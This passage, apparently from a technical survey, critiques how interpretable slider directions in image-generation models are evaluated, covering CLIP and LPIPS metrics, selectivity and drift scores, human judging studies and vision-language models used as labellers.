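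Re-scoring also covers only attributes that have a classifier. Yüksel and colleagues tested smiling and lipstick because these were the only attributes that all three methods had found and that had a StyleGAN2 predictor. Dalva and Yanardag's five labels all come from the directions they were testing, so an added hat or a changed background would not appear in their table.

### CLIP change and perceptual distance

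CLIP can score any attribute that someone can describe, which avoids the need for a trained classifier. The evaluation of Concept Sliders combines the change in CLIP score with LPIPS, the measure of visual difference. According to *FreeSliders*, the CLIP change averages the following over all slider settings $\mu$ except zero:

$$\Delta\text{CLIP}(\mu) = \bigl|\,a(x_\mu, c_+) - a(x_0, c_+)\,\bigr|$$

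Here $a(x, c)$ is the CLIP similarity between image $x$ and text $c$, $c_+$ describes the concept at full strength, and $x_0$ is the unedited image. A good slider is supposed to have a large CLIP change and a low LPIPS.

An average of this kind can prefer the worse slider. Here are invented CLIP similarities to "a very old person" for two age sliders:

| Slider setting | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Average CLIP change |
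|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First slider | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2.5 |
| Second slider | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 2.0 |

The first slider acts like a switch, since it jumps to its maximum at the first step and can't make anyone younger. The second covers a wider range in even steps but has the lower score. *FreeSliders* shows real cases of both faults, with sliders for age, glasses and clutter in a room, although it judges which slider is better by looking at a few examples.

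Taking the absolute value also removes the sign of the change, so a slider that makes people look younger when it should make them older gets the same credit as one that works.

*FreeSliders* replaces the CLIP change with two measures and keeps LPIPS for the third. Conceptual range compares the two ends of the slider by averaging the difference in their similarity to the positive text, such as "very old", and the difference in their similarity to the negative text. Conceptual smoothness is the standard deviation of the gaps between successive CLIP scores after rescaling, so lower is better. Preservation is the average LPIPS distance from the unedited image. In the example, the difference between the ends is larger for the second slider (6) than for the first (5). However, the definition of smoothness leaves out the unedited image, so as written it would miss the first slider's jump between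 0 and 1.

The ranking of two methods can depend on the slider settings used in the test. *FreeSliders* introduces a method that needs no training and compares it with Concept Sliders, using an overall score that combines the three measures. At the default settings, the new method scored 3.04 and Concept Sliders scored 2.26 over ten concepts with 100 seeds each. After an automatic search for a suitable range, the scores rose to 3.56 and 3.11. Concept Sliders with a tuned range therefore scored slightly higher than the new method at the default settings.

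The overall score also gives little weight to preservation, because it divides the range by one plus the LPIPS distance, which is small. If Concept Sliders' LPIPS distance tripled from 0.062 to 0.186, its overall score would fall from 3.11 to about 2.86.

None of these measures shows which other attributes changed. LPIPS measures the total change, including the change the user wanted. A strong age slider has to alter the skin and hair, so it gets a worse LPIPS score than a weak one. Glasses cover a small part of the picture, so adding them by accident might raise LPIPS less than a harmless shift in the background.

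Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models*, make a related criticism of CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches a text overall and can fail to show whether a small local edit succeeded. They use Qwen2.5-VL, a model that can read images and text, to grade how well each edit follows the request, preserves the person's identity, and looks natural. They also check identity with a face-recognition network.

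This grading comes closer to what a person would look for, but Ye and colleagues average the three grades. If each ran from 0 to 1, a slider that did nothing could get 0 for fidelity and 1 for each of the others, and so average 0.67. The face-recognition score would show that a slider had produced a different person, but probably not that it had given the same person a hat.

Zarei, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *SliderEdit++*, measure side effects one attribute at a time. Their benchmark is for sliders that control written editing instructions rather than discovered directions, but the measure would carry over. They move slider $k$ through its settings while the other sliders stay fixed, and score every image for another attribute $j$. The side effect is the average distance of these scores from their mean:

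$$D_{k \to j} = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a=1}^{A}\bigl|\,s_j(I_a) - \bar s_j\,\bigr|$$

where $I_1, \dots, I_A$ are the images. Unlike LPIPS, this leaves out the intended change. But a slider that has no effect gets a perfect score of zero, and averaging over all pairs of sliders can bury a serious side effect. If one slider of ten changes another's attribute by 0.9 and the remaining eight not at all, its average side effect is only 0.1.

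### Effect, drift and selectivity

*Measured Sliders* (Chen, Wei and Yin, 2026) reports the strictest published test of this kind. These researchers are a different group from the one that introduced the mutual information gap. Their test uses properties calculated from the pixels by formula. For example, lighting direction is the average brightness of the right half of the image minus that of the left half. Warmth is the average of red minus blue, and contrast is the standard deviation of brightness.

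To put these on a common scale, they divide each by its natural range $s_j$, the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles among ordinary generated images. Let $\Delta_j$ be the span of measurement $j$ as the slider moves through its settings on one image. For a slider meant to control measurement $k$,

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\Delta_k}{s_k}, \qquad \text{drift} = \max_{j \neq k} \frac{\Delta_j}{s_j}, \qquad \text{selectivity} = \frac{\text{average effect}}{\text{average drift}}$$

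A slider that moves lighting by 0.6 of its natural range, warmth by 0.2 and everything else by less has a selectivity of 3. Because the spans come from individual images, side effects in opposite directions don't cancel. A slider that warms half the pictures and cools the other half still has drift, even though its average effect on warmth is zero.

Chen and colleagues trained LoRA sliders on these measurements. The loss penalizes departures from a given change in the target attribute and any change in the other attributes. They compared the lighting slider with several existing methods on SDXL, using 553 prompts, one seed per prompt and five slider settings.

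| Method | Effect | Drift | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.039 | 0.085 | 0.45 |
| AttributeControl | 0.106 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
| AttributeControl, learned version | 0.101 | 0.254 | 0.40 |
| FreeSliders | 0.026 | 0.053 | 0.50 |
| Text Slider | 0.020 | 0.037 | 0.54 |
| Measured Sliders | 0.153 | 0.087 | 1.76 |

The methods in the first five rows all define lighting through text, and all have a selectivity near 0.5, which is about what chance would give. If a slider shifted all six measurements by unrelated random amounts from the same bell-shaped distribution, the effect would be the typical size of one shift, and drift would be the largest of the other five, which is about twice as big on average. The expected selectivity would be 0.51.

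The rank correlation between the slider setting and the lighting supports this reading. It was 0.995 for the measured slider but between −0.11 and 0.12 for the text-defined ones, so moving the text-defined sliders barely controlled the lighting. Some of this failure may arise because SDXL encodes its prompts partly with CLIP's text encoder, and CLIP handles spatial relations such as left and right poorly.

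Text can work better on a different model. FreeSliders, which was at chance level on the older image generator, reached a selectivity of 2.99 on the newer FLUX.1-dev. This was nearly the best result, close to the measured slider's 3.36.

A slider can also score well on these ratios and still have large side effects. On FLUX, the measured lighting slider had an effect of 3.07 and a drift of 0.92, so at least one other property changed, on average, by nearly its whole natural range. On SDXL the drift was only 0.09, but the lighting changed by just 15 per cent of its natural range. Effect and drift should appear next to selectivity, ideally measured at strengths where the effects match.

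A second test on SDXL used five sliders trained together, for brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint. Their average selectivity was 2.59, compared with 1.50 for the best competitor, FreeSliders. Selectivity ranged from 4.62 for brightness to 0.97 for saturation, and all four competitors did better on saturation.

The problem with saturation may come partly from how the properties are measured. Suppose a pixel has red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Making it more saturated might change them to 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which doubles its warmth from 0.2 to 0.4. Even a perfect saturation slider would therefore change the warmth of a picture with warm colours. Whether a slider changes only its own property depends partly on whether the listed properties can vary separately.

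### Several sliders at once

Users often want to move more than one slider at once, so Chen and colleagues also tested every pair and triple of the five. All the requested properties moved in the right direction in 96.7 per cent of the images for pairs and 86.1 per cent for triples. By chance, this would happen in 25 and 12.5 per cent.

The success rate drops more from pairs to triples than it would if sliders failed independently. In that case, a success rate of 96.7 per cent for pairs would mean 98.3 per cent for each slider and about 95 per cent for triples. The sliders must therefore interfere with one another more when three are active.

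Chen and colleagues also applied a stricter test than whether each property moved in the right direction. An image passed if each requested change was large enough and close to its target size, the inactive properties moved by no more than half their natural range, and the picture stayed similar overall. Only 45.2 per cent of images passed when two sliders were combined, and 15.1 per cent when three were, even though the sliders had been trained specifically to leave the other four properties alone.

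### What the scores for Measured Sliders can support

Most of the comparison scores the new method on the quantities in its own training loss, which gives it an advantage over methods that did not use them. Part of the improvement comes directly from penalizing changes in the other listed properties, which cut the largest side effect by 53 per cent on SDXL and 59 per cent on FLUX. The loss does not penalize changes in unlisted properties, such as facial expression.

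One check uses DINO similarity, which isn't part of the training loss. Images along the SDXL lighting slider averaged 0.957, equal to the highest among the existing methods, so the slider probably didn't rearrange the scene. A user could still care about changes too small to affect that score much.

All the properties are also low-level ones that a short formula can capture, unlike age, glasses or how British a car looks. Chen and colleagues cite SliderSpace as related work, but they compared only sliders that had a named purpose from the start. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how selective discovered directions are, but their measure is well suited to testing this.

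### The same audit for directions without names

To audit SliderSpace's directions for "person", one would list the attributes to measure before looking at any edited images, because a list made afterwards would tend to include the attributes that someone had already noticed the sliders changing. The list might include age, apparent gender, glasses, hats, smiling, hair length, pose, background, brightness and sharpness. Formulas can measure brightness and sharpness, and classifiers or a vision-language model can score the rest.

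The natural range of each attribute, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, would come from unedited images for the same prompt. This range works badly for yes-or-no attributes. If only 3 per cent of the portraits have glasses, the two percentiles are nearly the same, and dividing by their difference would make a tiny change look enormous. A better measure for these attributes is the share of images in which the attribute appears or disappears after the edit.

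The sliders then need comparable strengths. When Chen and colleagues gave their five sliders the same setting, the effects differed by a factor of 63. They then used four other pictures to choose a strength for each slider, aiming to change its intended attribute by 0.6 natural ranges, and this reduced the difference to a factor of 2.2. For an unnamed slider, one can raise the strength until any attribute on the panel has changed by that target amount. Some sliders may never reach the target, because they do very little or because their concept isn't on the panel, so these belong in a separate list.

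An unnamed slider has no intended attribute, so the natural target is the attribute it changes most. Choosing the target this way guarantees a selectivity of at least 1 on the images used to choose it. The imaginary slider with six random shifts, which scored 0.51 when its target was fixed in advance, would now score about 1.45, so a discovered slider with a selectivity of 1.5 might be no better than a random one. Choosing the target on half of the noise seeds and measuring selectivity on the other half removes the part of this advantage that comes from accidents of the sample. Running the same procedure on random adapters of matched strength shows how much of the advantage remains.

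Scores are comparable only when they use the same panel of attributes, because adding attributes raises the largest side effect even when the slider stays the same. With 20 other attributes instead of five, the random slider with a fixed target would score about 0.37.

The report should give each slider's main effect and largest side effect, and name both attributes. Averaging the side effects would be misleading because it can hide a large one. Suppose an age slider changes age by 0.6 of its natural range, glasses by 0.3, and 18 other attributes not at all. Dividing the main effect by the largest side effect gives a selectivity of 2, but dividing it by the average of all 19 side effects gives 38.

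The names also help identify duplicates. If "British Vintage" and "Teal Tinted Vintage" both had their largest entry under the decade of the car's design, they would be duplicate sliders for the age of a car.

Auditing 40 sliders on 100 new seeds takes 4,000 edited images at one strength, plus some extra images for choosing the strengths. SliderSpace generates more than 4,000 images at the start of its search. The panel will still miss attributes that nobody thought of. One could find some of them by having a vision-language model describe every difference it detects between the original and edited images, adding the frequent differences to the panel, and repeating the measurements on fresh seeds.

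## What human judges are asked and what their answers show

People can notice changes that are missed by classifiers and formulas, which measure only the attributes someone thought to list. Researchers have given people different tasks, and each supports a different conclusion. Some have asked people whether a direction makes one clear change, others have asked which of two sets of images they prefer, and a few have had them use the directions as controls to produce a given picture.

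### Judging one direction at a time

For *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space* (2020), eleven assessors with a background in machine learning or computer vision judged every direction from a chart. The chart showed how ten random images changed as the strength went from −8 to 8, and each assessor saw a different set of ten. The assessors answered two questions, in which $h$ is the direction and $z$ is the latent code: "Does h operate consistently for different z?" and "Does h affect a single factor of variation, which is easy-to-interpret?" A direction scored 1 if both answers were yes and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average scores.

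| Training images of the GAN | Number of directions | Random | Coordinate axes | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Anime faces | 128 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Celebrity portraits | 200 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet photographs | 120 | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

These questions suit a single slider because they cover both consistency and the number of concepts. The baselines also affect how to interpret the scores. For digits and anime faces, the search clearly found something that random directions lack. For portraits, that isn't clear, because a different draw of 200 random directions could easily shift the score by 0.03. For ImageNet, the coordinate axes, which require no search, did nearly as well as the discovered directions.

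Assessors who judge directions one at a time can't detect duplicates. When they sorted the interpretable ImageNet directions by type, 84 per cent of the random ones changed the picture's geometry, all by zooming. Most of the 0.19 for random directions therefore came from repeated versions of one concept. Searching for 120 directions instead of 15 raised the number of interpretable ones from 5 to 83. Voynov and Babenko note that larger sets often contain duplicates, so the number of different concepts was probably lower than 83.

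*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapted both the search and the test to diffusion models. The 16 assessors all had a background in computer vision, and two of them judged each direction. They saw eight examples of nine images each and gave a mark of 1 only if every example changed smoothly, all eight changed in the same way, and the change was easy to interpret. The average mark was 0.52 for digits, 0.36 for anime faces, 0.28 for celebrity portraits and 0.31 for dogs.

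The new criteria no longer require a single factor of variation. Zhang and colleagues describe one direction, which makes digits both thicker and wider, as entangled. It is also easy to interpret, so an assessor who followed the instructions could have given it a 1.

They left out random directions because these would make the images unrealistic. Any method would look good next to ruined images, but they could have weakened the random directions until the image quality matched. Without that baseline, the 0.28 for portraits is hard to interpret. Random directions scored 0.29 on portraits in the GAN study, although the model and criteria were different.

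Ranking the four models by human score also gives the exact reverse of ranking them by how accurately a reconstructor can tell their directions apart. The portrait model had the highest accuracy (0.93) and the lowest human score, while the digit model had the lowest accuracy (0.77) and the highest human score. Four models with different numbers of directions can't establish a general pattern, but they show that the two measures can disagree.

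Yüksel and colleagues asked less demanding questions to evaluate LatentCLR. They recruited 100 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them pictures of a bird called a bulbul. The original was between two edits, one in each direction. Participants answered yes, maybe or no to whether there was an "obvious content change" and whether the change was "semantically meaningful". The table gives the average number of directions, out of 32, that received each answer.

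| Question | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious content change? | 17.43 | 7.43 | 5.75 |
| Semantically meaningful? | 14.37 | 10.03 | 6.21 |

Yüksel and colleagues report that participants found 82 per cent of the directions meaningful and saw an obvious change in 80.59 per cent. These percentages match the table only if one counts every direction that did not receive a "no", and they appear to be swapped. $(32 - 5.75)/32$ is 82 per cent, but 5.75 is the "no" figure for the question about obvious change. Counting only "yes" answers gives 54 per cent for obvious change and 45 per cent for meaningfulness.

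Neither question tests whether the direction changes only one thing, or whether it changes the same thing in every image. A direction that turned the bird, moved it to a branch and blurred the background could get a "yes" to both. There were no random directions for comparison here either.

### Choosing between sets of images

In the SliderSpace studies, participants compared two grids of images without seeing what any single slider did. Gandikota and colleagues made one grid by applying three random SliderSpace sliders to each image, and made the other with a baseline method. The table shows how often participants preferred the SliderSpace grid. The first three rows come from the study of ordinary concepts, and the rest come from the study of art styles.

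| Baseline | More diverse | More useful | More creative |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-DMD | 72.4% | 66.0% | 68.1% |
| SDXL-DMD with a language model's prompts | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| SDXL | 65.3% | 61.2% | 59.2% |
| Prompts with real artists' names | 54% | 63% | not asked |
| Prompts with a language model's style names | 73% | 67% | not asked |
| Generic art prompt | 87% | 88% | not asked |

The art study used 1,000 pairs of nine-image grids. If the pairs were divided equally among the three baselines, the 54 per cent has a margin of error of about five percentage points, which fits Gandikota and colleagues' conclusion that the two sets were equally diverse. The 63 per cent preference for SliderSpace as more useful differs from an even split by much more than that margin.

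The paper gives no sample size for the study of ordinary concepts, but the sample may have been small. The three win rates against SDXL match 32, 30 and 29 wins out of 49 after rounding. With 49 comparisons, the true rate behind the 59.2 per cent could be from 45 to 72 per cent, which would be compatible with no preference. The 72.4 per cent win rate against SDXL-DMD would still be clearly above half.

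These results support the claim that SliderSpace helps people get varied and useful pictures. They don't show whether its sliders are separate or consistent, because no judge saw the same image with and without a given slider. The scrambled age and glasses sliders that leave diversity and FID unchanged would produce the same grids and therefore the same win rates.

A preference for diversity could even favour entangled sliders. An image with three active sliders differs from the original in three ways if each slider changes one attribute, but in up to twelve if each changes four, so a grid of images made with entangled sliders will probably look more varied. Random adapters of matched strength might also beat the unedited model on diversity, so they would have been a useful baseline here too.

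### Reproducing a picture with the controls

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people could use a model's controls. Participants saw a starting image and a target image from the same model, with a slider for each latent. Moving the sliders changed the starting image, and a meter showed how well it matched the target. Participants had to reach a set level of agreement (90 per cent for the simpler data), but could skip a target after about 30 seconds.

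Ross and colleagues checked whether the task worked by using models whose quality they already knew. They used two data sets: dSprites, which contains white figures that vary in shape, rotation, size and position, and Sinelines, which contains curves made by adding a straight line to a sine wave. For each data set, they built a model whose sliders controlled the five true factors and compared it with an ordinary autoencoder and a VAE. Fifteen people per data set tried all three models.

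| Model | DCI, dSprites | Targets reached, dSprites | DCI, Sinelines | Targets reached, Sinelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 0.21 | 34% |
| VAE | 0.40 | 51% | 0.40 | 63% |
| True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 1.00 | 83% |

The success rates follow the same order as the disentanglement scores, and the differences between the autoencoder and the true factors are too large to be due to chance. Even with perfect sliders, people failed on about a fifth of the targets, so the success rate for a real set of sliders should be compared with about 80 per cent rather than 100.

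A more familiar kind of test worked much less well. Other participants looked at a single picture and, with the help of example pictures, guessed whether one latent was low, medium or high. On Sinelines, they were right 81 per cent of the time for the autoencoder and 65 per cent for the true factors. On dSprites, they did better with the true factors. None of the differences was significant after correction for the study's 435 tests.

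Ross and colleagues asked a few people to think aloud and found that they matched pictures by eye without working out what the latent did. Some true factors were also hard to recognize, because a shape rotated by almost a full turn looks the same as one that hasn't been rotated. People can therefore pass a recognition test without understanding a direction, or fail it even when the direction controls a single true factor.

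For handwritten digits, which have no list of true factors, 105 people each tried one model. They reached 38 per cent of the targets with a five-latent autoencoder and 73 per cent with a five-latent model that had learned from labels to keep the digit separate from the handwriting style. With ten latents, the rates were 35 and 71 per cent. The gap was probably wider, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who reached none of the seven targets. This left 42 per cent of the people who tried the ten-latent autoencoder and 88 per cent of those who tried the other ten-latent model. Counting the excluded people as zeros would lower the ten-latent rates to about 15 and 62 per cent.

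Ross and colleagues argue that the main reason people do better with some models can't be that those models draw fewer different pictures, which would make the target easier to find by accident. The model with the true factors for Sinelines had the highest success rate, even though it can reproduce every curve exactly.

The digit study also suggests that people can agree on a label even when a latent changes more than one thing. In a separate session, participants could name the latents as they worked. For one latent of the best model, the names included "Rotation", "rotate" and "LR Skew", which are close enough to suggest a clear effect. For a latent of another model, two people wrote "6-7" and "7-6?", while a third wrote "ccw", presumably for counterclockwise. The first two agreed, but the latent seems to change both the digit and its slant.

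### Why entangled controls are hard to use

The age and glasses directions show why this task can expose a mixture that an orthogonality test misses. Suppose the target is the same person, one unit older, with the glasses unchanged. A judge can match one attribute at a time by eye. With the effects (1, 0.6) and (−0.6, 1), setting the first slider to 1 gives the right age but adds 0.6 of glasses. Undoing the change in glasses with the second slider makes the person 0.36 too old. Correcting the age then changes the glasses again, and the error shrinks by 40 per cent with each move.

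Someone who ignores the face and watches the meter does something else: they move each slider until the match stops improving, then turn to the next. If the meter measures the ordinary distance between the two pairs of attribute values, and an error below 0.1 counts as success, the number of moves is:

| Effects of the two sliders | Matching one attribute at a time | Watching the meter |
|---|---|---|
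| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0.6) and (−0.6, 1) | 5 | 2 |
| (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1) | 5 | 15 |

The meter makes orthogonal mixtures easy to use, because moving one slider never undoes the improvement from the other. A version of the task for SliderSpace should therefore hide the meter, or orthogonal mixtures could do well on it just as they can on the cosine test. In the actual study, the autoencoder did poorly even with the meter. People who couldn't understand its latents watched the meter instead, but this was slow, and they often ran out of time.

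Another problem with the meter was that eight of the ten people who thought aloud while working on the digits said its score didn't match their own sense of how similar two images were. A study could instead let participants decide when the pictures match, then compare their slider settings with the ones that produced the target.

Ross and colleagues also warn that dozens of sliders may overwhelm people. SliderSpace's 40 sliders could be tested five at a time, using target images made from the same noise seed with those five sliders set at random. This would show whether people can control the sliders in each group, but it would not detect duplicates in different groups.

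### Where the judgements can go wrong

Published figures usually show selected directions. Zhang and colleagues say that theirs include only directions they considered roughly disentangled. For portraits, an average score of 0.28 over 256 directions is equivalent to about 72 accepted and 184 rejected, a ratio readers can't infer from a page of good examples.

A small set of images can also miss occasional failures, even when nobody has selected the images. This mattered less in the GAN study because each of the eleven assessors saw new images. In the diffusion study, both assessors could have seen the same eight examples that happened to show no failures.

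A printed label can influence the judgement. Someone who reads "Futuristic" beside a car will look for futuristic features and may not notice that the car has also changed colour, so judges should describe the change before seeing any label.

Judges can easily miss small side effects even without a label. If each judge has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that an age slider also adds earrings, a single judge will miss the earrings 70 per cent of the time, but five judges working independently will all miss them only 17 per cent of the time. Researchers can measure the real detection rate only if the study includes some edits with side effects they added deliberately.

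None of the three studies of single directions reports how far the judges agreed, and an average score doesn't show it. An average of 0.30 over 200 directions could mean that all eleven judges accepted the same 60, or that each accepted 30 per cent at random, in which case a majority would accept only about 16.

Raw agreement can mislead when most answers are no. Two assessors who each accept 28 per cent of directions at random will still agree on 60 per cent of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

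$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. If the two assessors agreed on 80 per cent of directions, kappa would be $(0.80 - 0.60)/0.40 = 0.5$, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### Language models as labellers and judges

Gandikota and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label their sliders. They showed it several pairs of images, with and without a slider applied, and prompted it to identify the transformation. The prompt implies that there is only one, so a model that follows it will produce a fluent phrase even if the slider does several things, or something different to each image.

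They acknowledge that the labels are not always accurate. One slider for "scientist" was labeled "Black Lab Technician", although they could not tell from the pictures whether it produced a lab technician or a scientist. The label contains a race and an occupation, so if it is right, the slider changes at least two attributes. It is also unclear whether the two car sliders with "vintage" labels are separate.

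A label is a hypothesis about what the slider does. One can test it by giving the label to someone who hasn't seen the original examples and checking whether they can pick out the slider's edits on new images. A label that only sounds plausible won't help them. Even if they succeed, the label may describe only the most obvious part of the change.

Vision-language models can also score edits. *Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) uses them on videos, which have both fixed attributes, such as hair colour, and changing ones, such as expression. The model first lists the attributes and the possible values of each, such as blonde, grey and brown for hair colour. It then judges whether swapping part of one video's latent code for part of another's changes the intended attribute and leaves the others the same. The paper tests this approach on synthetic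 and real videos and presents it as a replacement for classifiers trained on each data set.

The same procedure would work for sliders and be much cheaper than paying people but, like re-scoring with classifiers, it would miss side effects on unlisted attributes. Broad categories can also hide a gradual change, such as brown hair becoming lighter but staying brown. Barami and colleagues justify using vision-language models as judges partly by citing evidence that these models agree well with people when grading answers to questions about images. Noticing an unrequested change between two nearly identical images is a different task, so agreement on it would need to be measured separately.

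Even a fairly accurate judge can report side effects that didn't happen. Suppose it is wrong about any yes-or-no attribute 5 per cent of the time, independently for the original and the edited image. An attribute that hasn't changed will then appear to change in $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5$ per cent of images. With ten unchanged attributes, 63 per cent of images would show at least one false side effect. Running the same judge on edits that people have already checked would show how much to subtract from the measured rate.

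### A study of single sliders

A study could test SliderSpace's claims directly by combining blind naming, recognition and an odd-one-out task. It would include all 40 sliders for one prompt, 40 random adapters that change the images about as much as the sliders do, and ten mixtures, each combining two sliders whose effects are well understood, such as age and glasses. Participants would not know which kind of direction they were looking at. The images would come from 200 new noise seeds, half for naming and half for the other tasks.

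In the naming task, five people per direction look at before-and-after pairs from the first half of the seeds. They list every change they notice, largest first, or answer that there is no consistent change. The deliberate mixtures show how often people notice a second change. If people report the glasses in only half of the age-and-glasses edits, a description of another direction that names one concept is weak evidence that the direction changes only that concept. With 90 directions, this takes 450 naming sessions.

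New participants then do the recognition task. They see a description from the first task, an unedited image from the second half of the seeds, and four edited versions made with different directions. They choose the version that fits the description. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. They never see the images used for naming, so they can't match pictures as Ross and colleagues' participants did. If they choose correctly much more often for the sliders than for the random adapters, the descriptions capture something that carries over to new seeds. A slider that always adds age and glasses together would also pass, but an accurate description of it would mention both.

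The odd-one-out task tests whether people can tell two sliders apart. Each trial shows three before-and-after image pairs, each from a different seed. Two are made with one slider and the third with the other, and participants pick the one that doesn't belong. If the sliders were duplicates, participants would be right about a third of the time. With 20 trials per pair of sliders, guessing would produce 11 or more correct answers less than 4 per cent of the time. Testing all 780 pairs of 40 sliders would take 15,600 trials, so a shorter version could start with sliders that have similar descriptions or a high cosine similarity between their effects.

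Like reconstructor accuracy, this last task can't detect orthogonal mixtures, so detecting them requires the descriptions. For the two vintage car sliders, if people can't find the odd one out, the sliders are probably duplicates. If they can, but describe both sliders as making the car older, the sliders are distinct but share a concept.
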